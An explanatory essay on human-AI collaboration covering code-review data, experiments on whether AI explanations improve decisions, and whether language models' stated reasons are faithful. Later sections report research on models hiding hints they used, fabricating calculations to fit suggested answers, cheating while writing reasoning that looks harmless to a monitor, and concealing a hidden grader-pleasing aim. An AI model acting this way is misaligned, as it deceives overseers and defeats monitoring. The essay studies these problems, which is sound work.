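| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If the percentages apply to those totals, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no second person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

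The available measures show no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that developers completed fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell a little. In the two weeks after completing an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a repair to the same repository than to submit a new feature. This seems to support the view that tests and records can replace understanding, at least for ordinary software.

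He and colleagues interpret it more cautiously. Their measures do not capture defects that nobody has noticed, service failures, or code that will be hard to change in two years. The company may have used AI first for safer changes, and its automated reviewers were part of the process being studied, so a high completion rate could just mean that approval had become easier. Reviews also teach developers about each other's code, which none of these figures measure. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and it cannot show how much understanding the company lost or whether that loss will cause problems.

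A comment is also an imperfect sign of understanding. A reviewer may study a change carefully and approve it without commenting, or comment after only a glance. The developer who submitted an AI-written change may have read all of it or none of it.

In practice, the company rationed human attention. People still reviewed some AI-written changes, and these took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. Someone has to know enough about the changes to sort them. A detailed explanation of every change would only give reviewers more to read, but a short, accurate note that a change affects how customers log in could get that change reviewed first.

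### Which work favours which view

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gunning and colleagues, who defend explainable AI, grant that some applications may not need explanations. Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate" but wants AI systems to keep a detailed log of what they did, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can assign responsibility after a failure. Zerilli and colleagues reject a double standard for AI and people but still expect reasons. The two sides still disagree largely about when a good track record is enough, which depends on the work.

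| Feature of the work | A record may be enough if | Reasons matter more if |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | There are many, and new ones resemble old ones | They are rare, or conditions keep changing |
| Results | People soon learn whether the output was right | The result comes late or remains uncertain |
| Mistakes | They are cheap or easy to reverse | They are serious and permanent |
| Information | The system has nearly all that matters | People know things that the system does not |
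| Coordination | Nobody has to adapt while the system works | Others have made plans that depend on it |

An agent that sorts scanned invoices overnight belongs mostly in the middle column, as long as somebody checks a random sample. The pump repair belongs in the last column, because the planner had hired a crane and knew about the sensor. Much programming falls between the two. Developers can reverse a faulty change within minutes if they notice it, but they may not discover for years that nobody understands the surrounding code.

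## Do explanations help people and AI work better together?

In the invented bottling plant example, the planner noticed a faulty sensor because her scheduling agent stated its reason. The example shows how an explanation could help, but not whether explanations usually do. Researchers have tested this by giving people a task and an AI system's advice, and giving some of them an explanation as well. People generally do better with the advice than without it, but adding an explanation has often not measurably changed how many answers they get right.

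### What counts as help

Suppose a person gets 70% of answers right alone and 80% with an AI system's advice. The advice has helped, but if the AI would have got 90% right by itself, the two together do worse than the AI alone. When a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, the result is called complementary performance, or synergy by some researchers. If accuracy is all that matters, only complementary performance justifies keeping both on the task.

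A simple model shows when it can happen. Take a choice between two answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. The AI is right with probability a. The person overrides its advice with probability h when it is wrong and with probability f when it is right. Since there are only two answers, overriding wrong advice always corrects it and overriding right advice always spoils it. This gives:

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

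The first term is the right advice the person accepts, and the second is the wrong advice the person corrects. The AI alone has an accuracy of a, so the partnership is more accurate only if h/f is greater than a/(1 − a).

Suppose the person corrects half of the AI's mistakes (h = 0.5) and overrides 5% of its right answers (f = 0.05). If the AI is right 85% of the time, joint accuracy is 88.25%, a gain of 3.25 points over the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, joint accuracy is 92.75%, a loss of 2.25 points. The person judges the advice equally well in both cases, but the better AI makes fewer mistakes to correct and gives more right answers that the person might override. With these values of h and f, the person lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time.

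Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, which corresponds to a low h. Appropriate reliance requires a high h and a low f. An explanation that only makes advice more convincing lowers both. Suppose that, for the AI that is right 85% of the time, it lowers f from 5% to 2% and h from 50% to 33%. The person then agrees with the AI in about 93% of cases instead of 88%, but joint accuracy stays at 88.25%.

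### Showing people the whole model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the most direct form of transparency. In four online experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, a weighted sum like the loan formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions.

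The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. However, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have improved people's estimates, because it was more accurate than they were.

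The researchers also included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predictions for these apartments were much too high. For the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than people who could not, apparently because seeing how the model worked made its mistake harder to notice. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

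Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted participants from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they were introduced to the model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights practically disappeared among participants who read a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. A warning about an odd input may therefore help someone checking an AI's work more than a full view of the calculation.

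### An AI no better than its partner

Several earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in nearly all of these studies, the AI alone would have done better than people assisted by it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people given the AI's advice with explanations 74.6%. An explanation can improve such a result simply by persuading people to agree with an AI that is more accurate than they are.

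Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. People who judged reviews earned a little for each right answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do just by copying the AI.

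Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, the estimated percentage chance that it was right. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had written or adapted from a textbook. Each group had about 100 people.

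On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence they reached 89%, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they reached 88%. People and the AI together also did better than either alone on the other two tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

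The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer increased accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. In the formula, f and h both fell. But on the book reviews, people who saw this kind of explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed them and begun to rely on the AI less.

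Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to solve the problem.

### Making people think first

An explanation can't help people who don't think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised and, for each replacement, gave the carbohydrates saved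 and the similarity in flavour.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced "cognitive forcing", a small obstacle meant to make people think. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
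|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had no AI did far better than anyone who saw its suggestion. In these cases the AI had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so people could have noticed the omission by comparing its list of ingredients with the picture. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it.

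With cognitive forcing, people caught more of the AI's mistakes but apparently also rejected more of its good advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the table implies that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately, and 67% with cognitive forcing. The experiment can't show whether the explanations caused any over-reliance, because no group saw suggestions without them.

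Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who trusted the AI more also did worse on the meals where it was wrong. A company that picks the design its users prefer could therefore pick the one that leaves the most mistakes uncorrected. People who enjoy demanding mental work also gained more from cognitive forcing than people who don't.

### Building a house with a robot

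Participants in these experiments judged one piece of advice at a time. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied a task closer to working with a colleague. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, people built a house with a simulated robot in the video game Minecraft. The robot collected materials and made some of the parts. The person could also collect materials, but only the person could build. They shared supplies through a chest, and the person could see the robot's view of the game but couldn't talk to the robot.

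The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions. Paleja and colleagues compared three displays. One gave no explanation, one gave the robot's current decision in a short phrase, and one showed the trees with the active branches highlighted. Since the robot used these trees, the explanations were faithful to how it made decisions.

In a first study, 48 people watched recorded games, which the researchers interrupted with questions. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees made them significantly better at predicting what it would do next. This supports one part of the case for understandable co-workers, that explanations can make them more predictable.

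In a second study, 30 people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house with the robot, once with each display. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the trees. Experts took longer with explanations. Those who saw only how the robot chose its own actions were faster than those who also saw what it inferred about theirs.

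Better prediction therefore did not always lead to better teamwork. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so reading the display took them more time than it saved. The groups were small, and the researchers separated experts from novices only after they noticed two clusters in the building times, so the difference between the groups needs confirmation. It is plausible, though, because novices have more to learn about the robot than experts do.

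Both experts and novices rated the robot with the decision trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, even though the trees didn't speed up either group. But in a 2024 study of AI teammates by Hauptman and colleagues, participants trusted the less explainable agent more. Neither result shows that the preferred partner was better to work with.

The timing of an explanation matters too. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) reports on COGLE, a system from DARPA's explainable AI programme. Users chose which of two AI-controlled drones was better for delivering supplies in the mountains. After each choice, the system compared the two flights in words, gave reasons based on each drone's abilities, and marked the risks on a map. These explanations had only a small effect on how well people learned to choose the better drone.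 Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision, while the user can still act on them. Learning to judge many interacting risks from a series of examples is also much harder than using a warning about the current flight.

In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found in simulated tasks that the effect of an agent's explanations on the team also depends on how much the partners rely on each other. Verhagen also found early evidence that people judge more accurately how far to trust an agent when they act jointly with it. In morally sensitive situations, people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. A test of accuracy wouldn't detect this effect, which matters to anyone who has to answer for an AI's work.

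### Combining a hundred experiments

A single experiment can give an unusual result, so researchers also combine results in meta-analyses. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and both together. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. A positive value means people and AI did better together.

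On average, the partnerships did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone were 55% accurate on the reviews, and the AI's help raised this to 69%, still below the AI's own accuracy. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when advice about it is wrong.

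Teams of people and AI did not do significantly better in experiments with explanations than in experiments without them, whether the teams were compared with people alone or with the stronger partner alone. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays and more to how people and AI divide the work.

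That advice may go too far. The analysis mostly compared different experiments, so a harder task or a weaker AI in one experiment could have hidden the benefit of a useful explanation. It also averaged good and bad explanations together. The result is a strong reason not to expect just any explanation to help, but a weaker reason to doubt one designed for a particular task.

### Explanations from language models

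Most of these experiments used highlighted words, lists of numbers or similar displays. A language model can explain its advice in fluent sentences, which people find easier to read. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations improve decisions. They gave 320 people short tables of facts about individuals and asked them to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course.

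All participants saw a prediction by OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of the cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation by the model in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. The explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations also made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

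In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. They first asked 27 people to work out the missing picture in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a written argument or a map of the important parts of the image.

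| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate but not more confident, and the explanation did the reverse. In a second study with 100 people, no form of support helped significantly more on these puzzles than the AI's answer alone.

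The result was very different for LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups and gave them ten questions each, chosen so that the AI was right on six. ChatGPT-5 produced the AI's answers and written explanations.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
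| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's own explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. The formula gives the same totals if h counts only cases in which the person also finds the right answer. For this group, it gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or about 72.5%. This was the only group more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

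This study is the clearest success among these experiments, but it needs to be repeated. Each group had only 20 people, and no group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the study can't show whether people working with AI also did better than people working alone. The article also gives identical test statistics for two different outcomes, and one of the statistics is probably a mistake. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, which had about 100 people in each group, explanations written by experts did not significantly improve accuracy on LSAT questions. The newer AI explanations may have been better, or the small study may have exaggerated their effect.

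*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several types of data, found a more modest gain. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it was split into parts. People followed the advice more often, with no measurable fall in how often they corrected wrong advice. But the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

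In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed their 2024 meta-analysis with a new one restricted to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Partnerships again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the stronger partner alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

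This time, partnerships in which the AI gave explanations had larger gains over people alone. This differs from the 2024 result but doesn't show that explanations helped people find mistakes. If an AI is better than its user, any explanation that persuades the user to agree with the AI more often will increase the gain over the user alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Dividing a task between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons.

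The automated method has its own weaknesses. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent disagreed with 17% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, mainly because it couldn't open the full text. Small experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Still, two largely separate collections of studies led to the same main conclusion, so the shortage of complementary performance is unlikely to be due to older technology.

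### Why people agree without becoming more accurate

Checking an explanation takes far more effort than agreeing with it. If people treat the presence of any explanation as a sign of competence, as Buçinca and colleagues suspect, explanations will make right and wrong advice equally convincing. Fluent language probably strengthens this effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes earlier research in which people noticed when a language model's answers were inconsistent, but were less sensitive to whether they were correct. Someone who checked only for consistency would accept a consistent argument for a wrong answer.

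Even a careful reader may have nothing to check an explanation against. Someone who can't solve a visual puzzle may not be able to judge a written argument about its pattern. In an LSAT question, all the premises are on the page, so the reader can compare each step of the argument with the text. This may be why explanations worked on the LSAT questions but not on the visual puzzles, though Cohen and colleagues did not test this separately.

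If so, designers should make advice easier to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that, in work by Kim and colleagues, explanations could increase reliance on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped users reject more of the wrong ones. It also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile, and that questions designed to make them reason about an answer help them recognise false claims. A source gives the reader information from outside the AI's own account, as the planner's knowledge of the new sensor did.

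The planner could do better than most participants in these experiments because she had information that the agent lacked. The participants usually had the same facts as the AI, or fewer than it had learned from, so they could correct it only by reasoning better. In the formula, the planner's extra information can raise h without raising f, because it gives her a reason to override only the advice that depends on the sensor, which she could identify from the agent's explanation.

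### From fifteen minutes to a working year

Participants spent about 13 minutes on Bansal and colleagues' reviews, 15 minutes on the meals, and usually less than 20 on the predictions about income and students. Most were online workers with no training in the task and no responsibility for the outcome. An employee who works with an AI agent for a year has more to lose from its mistakes and much more time to learn where it makes them.

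This could make explanations more useful than the experiments suggest. Professionals often know things the AI doesn't, and they can use an explanation to improve their mental model for later cases, even if it doesn't change the current decision. In the new meta-analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Although that comparison covers AI assistance in general, it is a reason not to treat online workers as typical users.

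Long experience could also make explanations less useful. The Minecraft experts lost time reading about a robot whose behaviour they could probably guess. People may stop reading explanations after a few hundred uneventful cases. In many experiments, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which helps people adjust their trust. But the planner may never learn whether a repair she postponed was urgent.

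Over-reliance on an agent is also harder to measure. In the meal experiment, a participant either followed the wrong suggestion or did not. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that older methods are difficult to apply to language models because they hold conversations, produce long and complex texts, and serve many purposes. A user may accept the agent's plan, reject one of its sources and rewrite half of its report. A single rate of agreement can't describe this or show whether the user redirected the work early enough to prevent a mistake.

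None of these experiments measured how explanations affect people who have worked with the same AI for months. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates do not establish how collaboration affects learning, lasting skills or the performance of organisations. A better test of the case for understandable co-workers would follow people such as maintenance planners for at least several months. They would all work with the same agent, but it would give reasons to only some of them. Researchers would record which bad plans the planners stopped, which good plans they spoiled, and how long they spent reading the reasons. The study would also need to continue through at least one change of model, because the planners' experience of the old agent might then mislead them.

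## When an AI co-worker states its reasons, are they the real ones?

In the invented case, the maintenance planner could correct her scheduling agent because the reason it gave for moving the repair was, by assumption, the real one. DARPA's list of questions users might ask began with "Why did you do that?" Many agents now run on language models, which answer that question in fluent sentences within seconds. This seems to be what the field originally wanted, but a fluent answer can be plausible without being faithful to the agent's real reasons, and the planner would have trouble telling the difference.

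### How a language model produces a reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. When the planner asks why the repair moved to Friday, the text contains the plant's data, the new schedule and her question, and the model continues it as it would any other text. If people often explain postponed repairs by late parts, the model is likely to write that a part was late, even if something else caused the change.

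MYCIN's WHY command read its answer from a record of the rules the program had used, but a language model keeps no such record. It can draw on some of its earlier internal results while it writes an explanation, so the explanation can be true, but nothing checks it against those results. The people and programs that grade the model's answers during training usually have only the text, so they can reward an explanation for sounding right but not for matching what happened in the network.

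*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says these self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. The problem extends to statements such as "I'm uncertain", which a colleague might take as a warning. In a test described in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), rewording the situation changed such statements even though the model's functional state stayed the same.

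Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. These steps are more likely to be the real reasons than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces its answer from text that includes them. However, other parts of that text can also influence the answer, and the steps may not mention them.

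### Hints that influenced the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions in prompts that contained a misleading pattern. In some prompts, for example, the right answer to every sample question had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the new question too, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models produced detailed arguments for it, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

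Those models wrote out their steps only because the prompt asked for them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason in writing. Their method works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint evidently made the difference.
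4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Otherwise, their reasoning generally presented the hinted answer as if they had reached it by working through the question. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

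These rates matter to anyone who reads an agent's reasoning to look for problems. Suppose an agent relies on something it should not in 20 of 100 decisions, and its reasoning mentions this a quarter of the time. A careful reader finds 5 of the 20 cases. The other 15 are among the 95 decisions that look clean, so finding nothing suspicious lowers the risk only from 20% to about 16%. If the reasoning mentioned the problem 90% of the time, the risk would fall to about 2%. A mention is useful evidence at either rate, but its absence means little unless the rate is high.

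The rate also varies with the test, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. Training in written reasoning seems to help, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this comparison used only one set of exam questions and only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people.

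Hint tests may also be too harsh. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any account in words must leave out most of what a large network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that hint tests marked as unfaithful were faithful by other tests. Letting models generate more text also raised the rate at which they mentioned hints, to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, but they do not claim that every chain is faithful.

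Between work partners, leaving something out can be as serious as saying something false. If the scheduling agent had written only that Friday would save overtime, its statement would have been true, but the planner would not have learned about the sensor reading. An explanation can be incomplete without harm only if it includes the facts its reader could act on.

Researchers have also found problems without planting hints. Barez and colleagues illustrate one with a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. A model might calculate the third side as 16 in one step, then use the correct value, 13, in the next without mentioning the change. Its final answer of 30 for the perimeter is right, but nobody could reach it by following the written steps. A reader can notice this fault because the steps contradict each other, but a shortcut that leaves the text consistent is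 much harder to detect.

Many researchers still treat written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and used a language model to classify their claims. About 22% of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that a model's written reasoning reflects its computation. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did. These numbers are small and come from an automated classification, although the researchers checked the medical papers more thoroughly.

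### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests show that a factor influenced an answer, but not how the network reached it. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can recognise, and traced how these features influenced one another and led to the output.

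When the model answered "What is 36+59?" with a single number, it used two paths at the same time:

- One path worked with rough sizes. It treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other path worked with the last digits. One feature responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and led to a sum ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

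The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without instructions and developed its own method.

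The researchers could test the traced paths by interfering with them, so the paths are more than another plausible story. The last-digit feature was also active when the model completed the year 1995 in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected, since 9 plus 9 is 18.

The schoolbook explanation is good enough for a user who only wants the sum, but it could mislead someone who wants to know when the model will fail. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95. The model would more likely make such an error by estimating the sum's size poorly, which could happen even when there is nothing to carry.

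Lindsey and colleagues also compared an easy calculation with a hard one. To find the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and its internal activity matched this explanation. It could not work out the cosine of 23,423. The researchers asked it to multiply this cosine by 5 and suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its supposed calculation to fit. In the easy case, it calculated correctly whatever they suggested.

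The planner can apply this finding without access to the network. If she asks "Did you move the job because the bearing is late?", she supplies an answer that the model may justify. She will probably learn more by asking an open question, or by asking again with a different suggestion and seeing whether the explanation changes to match.

Barez and colleagues argue that wrong explanations like these have a general cause. A network does many things in parallel, while an explanation gives one sequence of steps. To find the square root of 144, a model may both recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and match the question with similar ones from training. When researchers deleted the line with the multiplication from a model's written steps, it still answered 12. The sum and the cosine are only two examples, so they do not show how often explanations are wrong. Much of the evidence from inside models also comes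 from small ones, and the largest may differ.

### Keeping written reasoning informative

One response to these findings is to treat written reasoning as evidence, but not as a complete account. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposes having a second program read an agent's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages. The paper calls reasoning "monitorable" if this can reveal misbehaviour. That standard is easier to meet than faithfulness, because the text can leave out a great deal as long as it reveals the harmful part.

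Their main argument rests on how language models work. In the usual design, results pass only from earlier layers to later ones, and the number of layers is fixed, so the network can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token. For a longer calculation, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, which then goes back in through the first layer. On sufficiently hard tasks, the chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory, and people can usually read it because the model learned to write from human texts.

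Agents have sometimes written very openly about their actions. Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second would be useful to an accounts department because it reveals both the action and the outside source that prompted it.

The argument is weaker for easy tasks. The model can probably move one repair from Wednesday to Friday without writing down its reasoning, but it would need to write some down to plan a two-week shutdown with 60 connected jobs. On small decisions, the planner therefore depends on the model's habit of writing out its reasons, which Korbak and colleagues consider less reliable than a need to do so. They also warn that even on hard tasks, a harmful part of the reasoning could remain hidden.

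Developers can also make a model's written reasoning useless, sometimes by trying to improve it. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning but kept cheating on its tasks. Rewarding only the final result avoids this problem, but the reasoning may drift away from ordinary language over long training. In some newer designs, the model does part of its reasoning in numbers that it never turns into words.

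Users who can see an AI co-worker's chain of thought can report problems, but as Korbak and colleagues point out, a company that shows it to customers has a reason to make it look safe and tidy. They don't recommend for or against showing it, but they do ask developers to measure how well the chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results and consider them before releasing a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures: legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning that the answer needs).

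In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reported lower monitorability than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that the new model, despite its less informative reasoning, was less likely to break safety restrictions overall. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a new design in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language, although OpenAI's researchers said they had limited how much. Gizmodo pointed out that several of these researchers had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

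### Reading the network instead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued for such methods in April 2025. His essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, takes its title from the race between understanding AI systems and making them more powerful. In a passage quoted by Reece (2025), Amodei calls people's lack of understanding of the AI they create "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

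An Anthropic experiment shows what such a scan could add. Researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden aim of pleasing an automatic grader with known biases. The model had learned, for example, that the grader favoured poems ending with a verse about the poem itself. Training had also penalised it for mentioning these biases, and it tended not to reveal its aim when asked. The researchers nevertheless found features inside the network related to the grader's biases. In one test, suppressing these features reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, and an auditor of an ordinary product would not.

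In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that looks for concepts a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) explains that the researchers measure the average effect of each pattern of internal activity on the model's later output across many contexts. A pattern that tends to make the model write about France later counts as representing France, even while the model is writing about something else.

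*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, calls the set of these patterns the J-space. The same pattern for France can help the model name the country's capital, currency or continent. According to Anthropic's summary, a model without access to its J-space still conversed normally but could no longer do more demanding kinds of thinking.

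An auditor could use this method to look for a concept that affects an agent's work but never appears in its explanation. But most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space, so a decision based on a memorised association might not show up there. The paper compares the J-space with a theory about human consciousness, but the method can be useful for auditing even if the comparison is wrong.

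Older tracing methods also have practical limits. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that these methods captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the trace of a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent that spends an afternoon reconciling invoices reads and writes many thousands of words.

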